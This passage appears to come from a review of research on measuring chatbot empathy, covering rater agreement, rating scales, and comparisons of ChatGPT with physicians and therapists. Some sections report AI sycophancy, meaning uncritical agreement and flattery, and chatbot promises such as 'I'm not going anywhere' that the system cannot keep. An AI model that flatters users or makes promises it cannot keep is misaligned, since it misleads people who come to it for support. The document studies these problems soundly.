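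Kumar and colleagues used weighted kappa in the most thorough comparison of raters so far. They took 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which one person tried to support another who had a problem. Each dataset had its own framework of questions. Besides EPITOME, the frameworks were Empathetic Dialogues, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy and others about relevance and fluency. Perceived Empathy has nine questions, such as how much the reply would make the person feel cared for. Lend an Ear has six, including whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions.

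Three communication specialists, who co-wrote the paper, answered all 21 questions. The team compared their ratings with those of crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and those of the LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the median kappas over all 21 questions and the results for five individual questions.

| Question | Between experts (median pair) | Experts and crowdworkers | Experts and LLM |
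|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions (median) | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Emotional Reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Cared For (Perceived Empathy) | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Dismissing Emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and much less on whether a reply communicated understanding. Emotional Reactions fell in between, with kappas of 0.35, 0.53 and 0.56 for the three pairs of experts. It was also the only question on which crowdworkers matched the experts well, perhaps because most people can spot an expression of sympathy without training. The LLM's figure of 0.64 for this question is less certain, because a supplementary comparison of prompts gives 0.46 for the same model.

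Experts could probably reach higher agreement than 0.58. These three had little joint preparation, whereas coders normally practise together until they agree. Trained coders using a different scheme for comforting messages have reached 0.73 on a related measure of agreement.

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed. The others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, or demonstrated understanding.

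The comparison favours the LLM, whose median of 0.60 seems to put it level with the experts. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but compared the LLM with the median of all three, which smooths out individual quirks. The LLM's prompt also included several pages of guidance on empathic communication and three examples with the experts' scores. All 200 supporters were human, and replies from current chatbots may be harder to tell apart because they are more uniformly fluent and sympathetic.

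The judge's agreement with the experts was weakest on whether a reply dismissed emotions, with a kappa of 0.17. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better. A developer who relied on such a judge to screen a mental health chatbot could therefore miss many dismissive replies.

An LLM judge also applies the idea of empathy in its prompt. Kumar and colleagues' guidance favours validating feelings before solving problems, and it calls for a lower score when a supporter immediately suggests a therapist to someone who is overwhelmed. It recommends phrases such as "I'm not going anywhere; I care about you". This is good advice for a friend, but Branch and Covaci criticise this kind of promise from a chatbot because the system cannot keep it. A judge given this prompt might well score such a reply highly.

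Experts are not necessarily the right standard either. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who received the replies also rated how they felt. Across six questions, recipients' ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with crowdworkers' ratings and 0.11 with experts'. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers agree more because both are polite and give high scores. Kappa falls when one rater is consistently harsher, even if both rank the replies in the same order. Still, to find out whether someone felt heard, it is better to ask them than to have an expert read the transcript.

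LLM judges have trouble predicting users' ratings too. Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate the empathy ratings for 672 of their conversations. Its estimates correlated with the users' averages at 0.37, and it chose the right one of five levels 48.7% of the time. The team calls the result encouraging, but always answering "very good" would have been right 46.7% of the time, because users' ratings averaged out at that level in 314 of the 672 conversations.

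### Whether the parts measure different things

A separate affective score is informative only if it can vary independently of the other scores. On SENSE-7, ratings on the seven dimensions mostly rose and fell together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency that rises as items correlate more strongly, was 0.94 for whole conversations and 0.96 for single replies. With seven similar items, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation between them of about 0.69. Users gave contradictory ratings, such as "poor" on one dimension and "good" on another, in only 8.4% of the replies to which all seven dimensions applied. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect one underlying construct, although they consider the exceptions worth studying.

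Users' ratings of a chatbot's empathy may reflect more than empathy. Their overall empathy ratings correlated at 0.62 with whether the task had succeeded and at 0.66 with whether the interaction had been positive. One participant marked the chatbot down for cognitive understanding because it took four rounds of feedback to produce a usable plan for a backpacking trip. People who are satisfied with a chatbot probably rate it highly on most things, as clients seem to do with therapists they like.

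Experts had the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues calculated how well the experts' answers to each question could be predicted from their answers to the others in the same framework. In Perceived Empathy, eight of the nine questions had a variance inflation factor above 10, meaning that answers to the other questions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the answers to each of those eight. Separate scores for feeling "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" therefore add very little information. EPITOME's components are more distinct by design, because a coder can find a question in a reply that expresses no warmth.

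### Whether raters can tell warmth from agreement

A chatbot that takes the user's side often sounds warm, so an empathy score may partly measure agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that helps to check this. Inzlicht, who published a defence of empathic AI two years earlier, is a co-author. Readers of a conversation rate the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements. Three concern uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint; three concern obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery; and two concern excitement about the conversation.

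In two samples, of 291 and 295 people, each participant read one conversation between a user and a chatbot that researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Participants also rated the chatbot's empathy on a separate 12-item questionnaire. Perceived empathy correlated at 0.34 with uncritical agreement in both samples and at 0.45 with excitement, but it barely correlated with obsequiousness (0.09 and −0.06).

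Readers evidently don't mistake flattery for empathy, but they find it harder to separate empathy from agreement, or perhaps they regard agreement as part of empathy. The overlap is modest, since a correlation of 0.34 corresponds to about 12% of the variation. It may also be partly due to tone, because the researchers did not vary warmth and agreement separately, and a chatbot told to challenge people may have sounded colder too. Even so, measuring both would help show whether a chatbot is empathic or merely agreeable.

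LLM judges made these distinctions less clearly than people did. Human readers rated the flattering and challenging chatbots only about 0.4 points apart on excitement in each sample. GPT-4 rated them 2.2 points apart, and Claude and Gemini rated them nearly as far apart or farther. Rehani and colleagues conclude that LLMs can apply the scale as people do. The LLMs did identify the sycophantic chatbots reliably, but they seem to have raised their scores on everything once they detected sycophancy. They also rated many more conversations than the human readers did, which might explain some of the difference.

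### Whether the scores predict wellbeing

Much of the research on empathic chatbots doesn't measure their empathy directly. *Empathic Conversational Agent Platform Designs and Their Evaluation* (Sanjeewa, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of empathic chatbots for mental health published up to September 2023. People evaluated the chatbot in 16 of them, but only five studies evaluated its empathy directly, all by self-report. Only one of the 19 combined user and expert evaluations.

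Only five of the studies defined empathy, and their definitions differ greatly. One defines it as the ability to feel other people's emotions and experiences, which is affective empathy in the full sense. Another defines it as "making the impression of a credible and trustworthy conversation partner", which doesn't require sharing anyone's emotions. Pooling empathy scores from studies like these would mix measures of several different things.

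*Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (Gong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) covers 132 studies and reports weak links between automated performance scores and users' wellbeing. Many of these scores compare the chatbot's text with a reference answer. BLEU, for example, counts overlapping words and phrases, so a consoling reply can score badly if it is worded differently from the reference. Other scores measure how varied or predictable the text is. There is little reason to expect any of them to track whether a user becomes less depressed.

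The review counts and sorts methods but does not pool correlations, so "weak links" means that studies seldom connect the two kinds of evidence and is not an estimate of how strongly they are related. Of the 126 studies that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants. The review excluded people with severe mental illness, and its searches ended in June 2024, so newer chatbots are largely missing.

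To validate an empathy score for mental health, researchers would have to score a chatbot's replies, follow the recipients for weeks and see whether those who received higher-scoring replies improved more. Even then, people might have rated the chatbot more kindly because they were improving, as can happen with therapists. Using scores from outside coders would avoid this problem. But Elliott and colleagues found almost no relation between outcomes and how often human therapists made empathic reflections, so counting sympathetic sentences may not work any better for chatbots.

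### What an "affective empathy" score records

The "affective" or "emotional" scores from these instruments measure how much concern a reply expresses, how well it seems to recognise an emotion, or how emotionally responsive the chatbot seemed to the user. None of the instruments compares a feeling in the user with a feeling in the chatbot. Even when an item explicitly mentions emotional empathy, as in a Swedish study with clinicians, raters are judging the chatbot's words.

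Scores on EPITOME, PETS and SENSE-7 could rise as emotional sharing falls. A calm reply to a furious user could score highly if it named the anger and expressed concern. A reply that expressed fury on the user's behalf would be closer to affective empathy, but many raters would probably mark it down as unhelpful or alarming.

Such scores are still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot if the same kind of people rate both on the same messages and someone checks for length and agreement. A higher score then means that those raters found the new version more caring or perceptive. Researchers would have to look inside the model for evidence of shared feeling, and study the people who use it for evidence of recovery.

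## Studies in which outside readers rate AI and human replies

Much of the evidence that chatbots seem empathic comes from people who were not in distress and were judging replies to someone else's problem. Researchers take a message from someone who wants help, or write one themselves, and collect one reply from a person and another from a chatbot. They delete obvious clues, such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and show the replies to raters, who may be clinicians, students or paid members of an online panel. The raters score how empathic each reply seems (perceived empathy), often by answering a single question. This method is cheap and quick, and it lets researchers hide which reply came from a machine.

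### Doctors and ChatGPT on Reddit

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for these studies in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They randomly drew 195 questions that physicians had already answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, they put each question to ChatGPT in a new session. For each question, three health professionals from a panel of five read both replies without knowing who had written them. They chose the better reply and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for "the empathy or bedside manner provided".

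The raters preferred ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's replies received an average empathy score of at least 4 ("empathetic") on 45.1% of the questions, compared with 4.6% for the physicians' replies. This tenfold ratio, the figure people usually quote, depends on the cut-off. The average empathy score was 3.65 for ChatGPT and 2.15 for the physicians, so the average ChatGPT reply fell slightly short of "empathetic".

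One questioner had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. In three sentences, the physician said it sounded as if they would be fine, told them to flush the eye, and mentioned that they could call a poison line. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye, when to seek care and why blindness was unlikely. ChatGPT's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician's scored 2.33. One might expect a reply like the physician's from someone answering a stranger for free, and it wasn't unkind. Across the sample, physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211.

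Ayers and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the study. All five raters were co-authors, and nobody had validated the empathy question. The raters may have mistaken length for empathy. Because the replies answered general medical questions, the results are only indirect evidence about mental health.

### Crisis responders and couple therapists

A fairer comparison would use human writers who were trying to be empathic. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers wrote ten first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and had GPT-4 reply to each. For the first two experiments, they collected human replies from ten online participants and kept those from the five whom research staff ranked most compassionate. For the last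 two, the human replies came from five volunteers at a Toronto distress line, trained to support callers in crisis.

In the third experiment, raters who did not know who had written each reply scored GPT-4 about 0.8 points above the crisis responders on a five-point compassion scale. Raters who saw truthful labels scored it about 0.4 points higher and still preferred its reply 62% of the time. The fourth experiment labelled all replies and asked about understanding, validation and caring separately. GPT-4 led on all three, most clearly on caring (3.24 against 2.69). Its lead in compassion was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

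The crisis responders may be an easier benchmark than they sound. They normally help people by telephone, where they can hear how a caller is reacting and adjust, but in this study they wrote a single message about a situation the researchers had supplied. In a supplementary comparison, raters found the selected online participants no less compassionate than the crisis responders, which suggests that crisis training adds little to a single written reply.

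In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), thirteen experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had a month to answer couple-therapy scenarios. They knew they were competing with ChatGPT, and they voted on which of their colleagues' answers to enter. The researchers picked the best of several ChatGPT answers. For each of 18 scenarios, 830 members of an online panel read either the therapist's answer or ChatGPT's. They rated it on five qualities associated with good therapy, including empathy, and guessed who had written it.

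The panel gave ChatGPT's replies an average of 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists' replies 26.1. Hatch and colleagues describe this as a large difference (d = 1.63), but it amounts to about a third of a point on each seven-point item. The ratings predicted by their statistical model have a standard deviation of about 3.1, which would put d nearer 0.5. ChatGPT's instructions also defined most of the qualities the panel would rate and told it to optimise them. Still, the therapists had every opportunity to do well and did not score higher than ChatGPT.

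### Pooled results

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of LLMs and health professionals. They included only studies based on messages from real patients or forum users, which excludes invented scenarios like those in the last two studies. In 13 of the 15, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the professionals. A slightly different set of 13 studies had figures suitable for pooling, and these gave a standardised mean difference (SMD) of 0.87 in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). On that estimate, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reply would be rated more empathic than a professional's 73% of the time.

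The size of the lead varied widely between studies. I², the share of variation between results that reflects more than chance, was 97%. ChatGPT outscored patient relations officers answering complaints by 2.08 standard deviations, while dermatologists outscored ChatGPT by 0.99. The most famous study, by Ayers and colleagues, is far from typical, with the second-highest figure of the 13 (1.91). GPT-4 had a clear lead across nine studies (1.03), and GPT-3.5 had a smaller and less certain one across four (0.51, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16).

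Only one of the 15 studies used a validated empathy questionnaire, and it found the smallest lead of any study that favoured ChatGPT, at 0.15. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be serious in six studies and moderate in the other nine. All the raters were observers, and clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records in only two studies. The only pooled study about mental health support compared GPT-4 with licensed professionals answering questions on social media. It found a lead of 0.97 for GPT-4, but its raters were one psychology undergraduate and one intern.

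Other reviews also favour AI. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found an SMD of 1.02, but their review overlaps with Howcroft's and so does not independently confirm it. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a third estimate of 0.54, from 19 comparisons that all favoured AI. The higher ratings for AI's written replies are therefore fairly well established, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from half to one standard deviation.

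Most of this evidence concerns GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026) covers two later models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, again with questions from Reddit. Physicians' replies received a higher proportion of negative empathy ratings than the chatbots' replies. But GPT-5's replies received a higher proportion than Gemini's, so a recent model's replies aren't necessarily more empathic.

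### Scoring emotional empathy separately

Most of these studies treat empathy as a single quality, but Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked about its three parts in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*. They used an advice column in the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, where psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists answer readers' letters about relationships and mental health. They gave GPT-4 twenty past columns as reference material and told it to write like a professional psychologist. GPT-4 then answered six other letters, and the researchers lightly edited its answers to remove signs of AI writing, such as bullet points.

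Forty-three licensed clinicians, 40 of them psychologists, read an average of 2.4 letters each, with GPT-4's and the expert's answers to each letter. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it, and guessed the author. The table gives the average scores by actual author and by guessed author.

| Score (1–5) | GPT-4 wrote it | Expert wrote it | Rater guessed AI | Rater guessed expert |
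|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |

GPT-4's answers scored higher than the experts' on all four measures, but only the differences in emotional and motivational empathy were statistically significant (p = 0.02 for each). This is moderate evidence, because the study didn't correct for testing several measures at once. The team had planned for 64 clinicians but stopped early for lack of time and money. About two-thirds of the expert answers came from one columnist, so the clinicians were largely comparing GPT-4 with one person's style.

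GPT-4 led by 0.40 on emotional empathy and 0.28 on cognitive empathy, but the difference between these leads is too small in a sample of this size to show that it is better at emotional empathy. The three empathy items also had an average correlation of 0.74, so clinicians who scored an answer highly on one usually scored it highly on the others. The questionnaire may have contributed to this correlation, because it defined emotional empathy as the ability to "share and understand" others' feelings, and understanding is the cognitive part.

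*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) measured emotional empathy by asking raters whether the writer of a piece of advice "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". The raters read 50 pieces of advice by people and 50 by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend whose relationship might be ending. In the first experiment, with 641 raters, GPT-4 scored higher for cognitive empathy (4.08 against 3.56) and motivational empathy (4.23 against 3.92). People scored slightly higher for emotional empathy, but the difference could be due to chance. Across this experiment and a second one with 500 raters, neither source had a consistent advantage in emotional empathy.

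The different wording probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Writers can show that they have had a similar experience by mentioning it, and Gueorguieva and colleagues found that people do this much more than chatbots. In their samples, 17% of replies by people with psychology degrees and 68% of popular Reddit comments contained a personal disclosure. In the first sample, the LLMs' replies contained none. Festor's GPT-4 texts may even have had an unusually good chance of scoring well on this item, because the model was told to sound human and the team picked the texts that readers had found most human. The claim that chatbots show more empathy than people is weakest for the kind of empathy that critics say chatbots lack.

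### Guessed and assigned authors

The Swedish clinicians identified the author correctly only 45% of the time, no better than chance, but their guesses were strongly related to their scores. For emotional empathy, answers they attributed to an expert scored 1.70 points higher than answers they attributed to AI, a gap four times GPT-4's actual lead. In about 94% of cases, they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written.

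Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. But the study did not randomly assign the clinicians' beliefs about who wrote each answer, so their opinion of an answer could have influenced their guess about its author. Someone who thinks that machines are cold may conclude that a machine wrote a cold answer. The same problem affects the couple-therapy study, whose panel also guessed who wrote each answer. It gave an average of 29.5 to answers it attributed to therapists and 23.8 to answers it attributed to ChatGPT.

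Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) showed each participant one of 65 questions used by Ayers and colleagues, with one reply. They told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The 1,454 participants in the analysis imagined being the patient and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

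ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when labeled as a physician's and 3.30 when labeled as a chatbot's. Physicians' replies averaged 2.58 and 2.33 with the same labels. So using ChatGPT's text instead of a physician's raised the score by about 1.0, while using a physician label instead of a chatbot label raised it by 0.3. Elsewhere the paper gives overall averages of 3.25 for ChatGPT and 2.60 for physicians, which would make the effect of the text 0.65. These averages are inconsistent with the four figures above, but either way, the text affected the score more than the label did.

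The table compares the four studies. A positive figure in the third column means that AI-written texts scored higher. A positive figure in the fourth means that texts scored higher when raters believed a human had written them.

| Study and measure | How raters came to a belief about the author | AI text minus human text | Believed human minus believed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke Föyen and colleagues, emotional empathy (1–5) | Guessed | 0.40 | 1.70 |
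| Hatch and colleagues, five qualities (5–35) | Guessed | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Ruben and colleagues, empathy (1–5) | Researchers told them | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Festor and colleagues, emotional empathy (1–5) | Researchers told them | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The large effects of belief appear only where raters guessed, as they would if raters were inferring the author from how warm the text seemed. Neither of Festor's differences was statistically significant. The assigned labels in Ruben's study did make a real difference, and in Ovsyannikova's experiments truthful labels roughly halved GPT-4's lead, but they did not reverse it. (How people react to the label when the reply is about their own trouble is a separate matter.)

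Raters can sometimes tell which replies come from AI even when the source is hidden. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025) compared advice about medicines from physicians and ChatGPT, and its three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers in 209 of 210 judgements. When raters recognise the AI's replies, their opinions of AI may affect their ratings.

### What earns the high scores

Raters prefer ChatGPT's replies partly because they are longer. Raters in the study by Ayers and colleagues preferred ChatGPT's replies to physicians' 78.6% of the time, but only 62.0% of the time when the comparison was limited to the longest quarter of physicians' replies. In one of the studies that Howcroft's team reviewed, ChatGPT's full replies to plastic surgery patients outscored those of the clinic's staff, but its brief replies had no significant lead. In the study by Hatch and colleagues, ChatGPT's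 couple-therapy answers were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. The researchers also used software to score the answers for empathy, and ChatGPT's lead fell from 0.75 to 0.25 standard deviations after they adjusted for length and types of word. Because there were only 36 answers, the adjusted figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.73 to 1.18.

A longer reply may look like a sign of care because a person usually needs more time to write one. In the study by Ruben's team, trained assistants coded 13 features of the replies without knowing who had written them. The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with physicians averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT 1.11. Perry argues that empathy is valuable partly because it uses up someone's limited time. Raters seem to respond to how much time a reply appears to have taken, even though a chatbot can produce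 200 words as easily as 50.

But length cannot fully explain the ratings. Gueorguieva and colleagues had 27 people with psychology degrees answer Reddit posts as a close friend would. Their replies averaged 234 words. Replies from two LLMs, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, averaged 147 and 166 words but scored higher for empathy (4.14 and 4.20, against 3.71). In the comparison of advice about medicines, physicians outperformed ChatGPT overall, although their typical answer was less than half as long.

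Coders in Ruben's study found more validation of feelings, reassurance, signs of listening, collaborative language and encouragement to follow up in ChatGPT's replies than in the physicians'. Some of these features predicted participants' ratings. All the coded features together accounted for 62% of the variation in empathy scores among physicians' replies, but only 22% among ChatGPT's.

Chatbots also tend to arrange these elements in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues divided replies into ten "tactics", such as validation, paraphrasing, advice and questions, and searched for recurring sequences. In the template they found, a reply may open with an expression of emotion, then alternates between paraphrasing the person's situation and validating their feelings. It then gives advice and information, often with more paraphrasing, and may return to encouragement before giving further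 advice.

A reply to the student who failed her exam might follow the template like this (the wording is invented):

- Expression of emotion: "I'm so sorry you're going through this."
- Paraphrase: "You've failed an exam and pulled away from your friends."
- Validation: "It's completely understandable to feel ashamed."
- Advice: "You could start by texting one friend you trust."
- Encouragement: "You've got this."

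In the first sample, the template fitted 83% to 90% of the replies from each of three LLMs and 40% of those by people with psychology degrees. In a second sample, it fitted 60% to 83% of replies from newer LLMs and 6% of popular Reddit comments. Where it fitted, it usually covered more than 80% of the reply. In the first sample, at most 11% of any model's replies contained a question about the person's feelings or situation. The template reply to the student is kind and reasonable, but it doesn't include a question about what she is afraid her friends would say.

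Gueorguieva's team described the template but did not test whether it causes the high ratings. An experiment could test this by rearranging the same elements or removing some of them. The team also notes that the pattern may become noticeable only after several conversations. Raters who see a handful of replies, each to a different person, have little chance to tire of it, but someone who confides in a chatbot every evening might.

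### From a well-written reply to a benefit

These studies can show that readers, including clinicians, find an LLM's messages at least as caring as those professionals write under similar conditions. This is useful to know when the chatbot's job is to help write messages, which does not require it to act as a therapist. Ayers and colleagues suggest having chatbots draft replies for doctors to check, and Howcroft and colleagues suggest having doctors write the content and chatbots improve the tone.

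Studies that use outside raters cannot show that a reply helps the person who receives it. Nobody followed up with the people who had asked about their eyes or coughs on Reddit, and the people in Ovsyannikova's accounts were hypothetical. Quartz similarly criticizes the couple-therapy study because the raters' own wellbeing did not depend on the answers. In the research on raters, outsiders' scores also agreed poorly with recipients' scores. People who rate a chatbot's empathy highly may still choose human support, as Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found in the four studies reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*.

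Defenders of these studies can argue that a reply may still need to express empathy well in order to help. A message that seems cold to most readers is unlikely to make its recipient feel understood, and a person who feels dismissed may not return or follow the advice. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based chatbots are unlikely to harm patients through a lack of empathy.

This argument is reasonable up to a point. If warmth is a precondition, the ratings remove one reason to expect chatbots to fail. But there may be a threshold above which more warmth adds nothing. Improving a reply from "slightly empathetic" to "empathetic" might then matter a good deal to the person reading it, while improving it further to "very empathetic" might make no difference, even though outside raters would add a point in both cases.

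## What a single empathic reply or conversation does for the person receiving it

Some researchers ask the person who received the reply. Participants describe a problem of their own, imagine one, or go through an unpleasant event the researchers stage. They then get a reply from a chatbot or a person and report how they feel, usually within minutes. This comes closer to the student's situation than ratings from outside readers do, although the participants are mostly students and members of online panels rather than patients.

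### Mood after being left out

*Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) describes an experiment that predates LLM chatbots. Its 128 participants each created a profile on what looked like a social network. Scripts gave each participant's profile one "like", while the six other profiles received four on average. Participants' mood fell. Half of them then talked to Rose, an animated character with a synthetic voice and prewritten lines. They mostly chose their answers from menus. If they said they had felt ignored, Rose replied, "Oh, what a pity! I can't tell you how sorry I am." The other half answered the same questions on a form that thanked them for their feedback.

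Afterwards, the people who had talked to Rose rated their mood at an average of 3.77 on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive), and the others averaged 3.45. Both averages were below the midpoint of 4. The standardised difference was 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true effect could be negligible or fairly large.

It is also unclear whether sympathy made the difference. Rose had a face and a voice, joked about herself, and gave participants a reason not to take the snub personally by suggesting that the others had probably been distracted. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they compared differed in both empathy and the presence of a chatbot.

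### Feeling heard after harassment

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand's *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a study of verbal harassment. The team collected replies from members of the public, mental health professionals and four LLMs to six abusive online comments. They then asked 431 other people to imagine that a stranger had sent them one of the comments on social media. Each participant read three replies, one by GPT-4o, one by a professional and one by a layperson, and rated each on seven-point scales. The instructions described each reply only as the response they got when they "reached out for support".

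GPT-4o's replies made participants feel more heard (5.43 vs. 4.15, d = 0.82) and more able to cope (5.45 vs. 3.83, d = 1.15) than the professionals' replies did. The laypeople's replies did about as well as the professionals' and were slightly better at validating emotions.

The results were much the same for the 239 participants who had experienced online harassment. They may have imagined the situation more accurately than the others, but they too were reacting to a comment that nobody had just sent them, so the experiment did not measure relief in people who were upset.

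The coping result needs particular care because participants rated, for example, whether the reply helped them make a plan of action, and a reply containing more advice would naturally score higher. The LLMs' replies contained an average of 5.6 coping strategies and the human replies 1.3. About 65% of the LLMs' strategies involved tackling the problem, for example by confronting or reporting the harasser, while 56% of the professionals' involved avoiding it, for example by ignoring or blocking them. Nobody tested which advice works better. Someone might feel well equipped after reading GPT-4o's reply, confront the harasser and receive more abuse.

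### The label effect

Who people think wrote a reply also affects how they respond to it. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak studied this in *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply to it from either a person or an AI. The researchers labelled each reply as human or AI, sometimes falsely.

The AI's words made people feel more heard than the human writers' words did, but people felt less heard when replies were labelled as AI (the label effect). According to a summary by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so correctly labelled AI and human replies left people feeling about equally heard. This is the relevant comparison in practice if users know what they are talking to.

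Yin's team suggests that the AI did well partly because it offered emotional support and limited its practical suggestions. In the harassment experiment, GPT-4o's replies made many practical suggestions, yet people still felt more heard. People facing a threat may welcome advice more than people who want to talk through a complicated situation, but neither team tested this.

In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran a larger test of how labelling a reply as human or AI affects people, with 6,282 participants in nine studies. Participants shared an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply, but the team told some of them that a person had written it. These participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive than the others did, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. The effect held across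 reply lengths, delays and LLMs. Among participants who believed a person had replied, those who suspected that the person had used AI rated the reply lower.

In one of the studies, the AI wrote replies that emphasised understanding the person (cognitive empathy), sharing their feelings (affective empathy) or caring about them (motivational empathy). Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, a summary from a co-author's institute, reports that labelling a reply as human or AI hardly mattered when the reply conveyed understanding, but did matter when it claimed to share the person's feelings or to care about them. A chatbot can evidently say "you seem ashamed" with little loss of effect, while "this breaks my heart" works better from a person.

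Labelling a reply as AI-written usually makes it seem only slightly less empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which readers found the same medical advice more empathic when they believed it came from a person alone (d = 0.27). Advice labelled as coming from a person working with AI seemed no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. This complicates proposals to have chatbots draft doctors' messages, because telling patients about the AI might undo some of the warmth it was meant to add.

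People's beliefs about an AI's motives also affect how they judge it. Tagesson and Stenseke describe an experiment in which Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) led participants to believe that an AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no particular motive. Those who expected it to care found it more empathic and more effective. But the participants judged effectiveness themselves, so the result doesn't show that the AI helped them more.

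Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Nautilus reports that 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human. This probably reflects how strongly they felt more than what they would do when distressed. Some participants chose to wait just to have a person read their story, even without a reply. That result is more informative, because better wording can't have been their reason for waiting.

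### When a machine is easier to face

A supportive reply can also help more when people believe it came from AI. In Raveendhran and Foulk's *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), 600 people took part in a simulation in which they arrived late for work and their supervisor was rude to them. They wrote about it to what they believed was either a co-worker or an AI system, and everyone heard the same recorded message of support. People who thought the message came from AI were less worried about being judged and reported less anxiety (3.19 against 3.73 on a five-point scale, d = 0.57) and less stress (d = 0.37) than those who thought it came from a co-worker.

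A second experiment with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline, in case the co-worker might have done worse because few people want a colleague to know that their boss has told them off. The stranger did no better than the co-worker, and AI still had an advantage, though a smaller one (d = 0.30 for anxiety against the two human groups combined).

These results contradict those of Rubin's team, who found fewer negative emotions when people believed a human had replied. The situations may explain the difference. Arriving late is mildly embarrassing, so participants had a reason to fear being judged, while Rubin's participants chose their own experiences and may have wanted company more than discretion. The student who failed her exam might want both company and discretion. Timing may also explain the difference, because Raveendhran and Foulk ran these two experiments in 2021,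 before ChatGPT, when few participants could have confided in a capable chatbot.

Low expectations may help a chatbot as well. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity for empathy at 6.41 out of 7 and AI's at 2.69. In later experiments with real conversations, AI exceeded people's expectations for empathy by more than human helpers did, and this was associated with higher ratings of its support. If low expectations do help, some of the advantage should fade as people get used to chatbots that sound kind.

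### Choosing a human, rating AI higher

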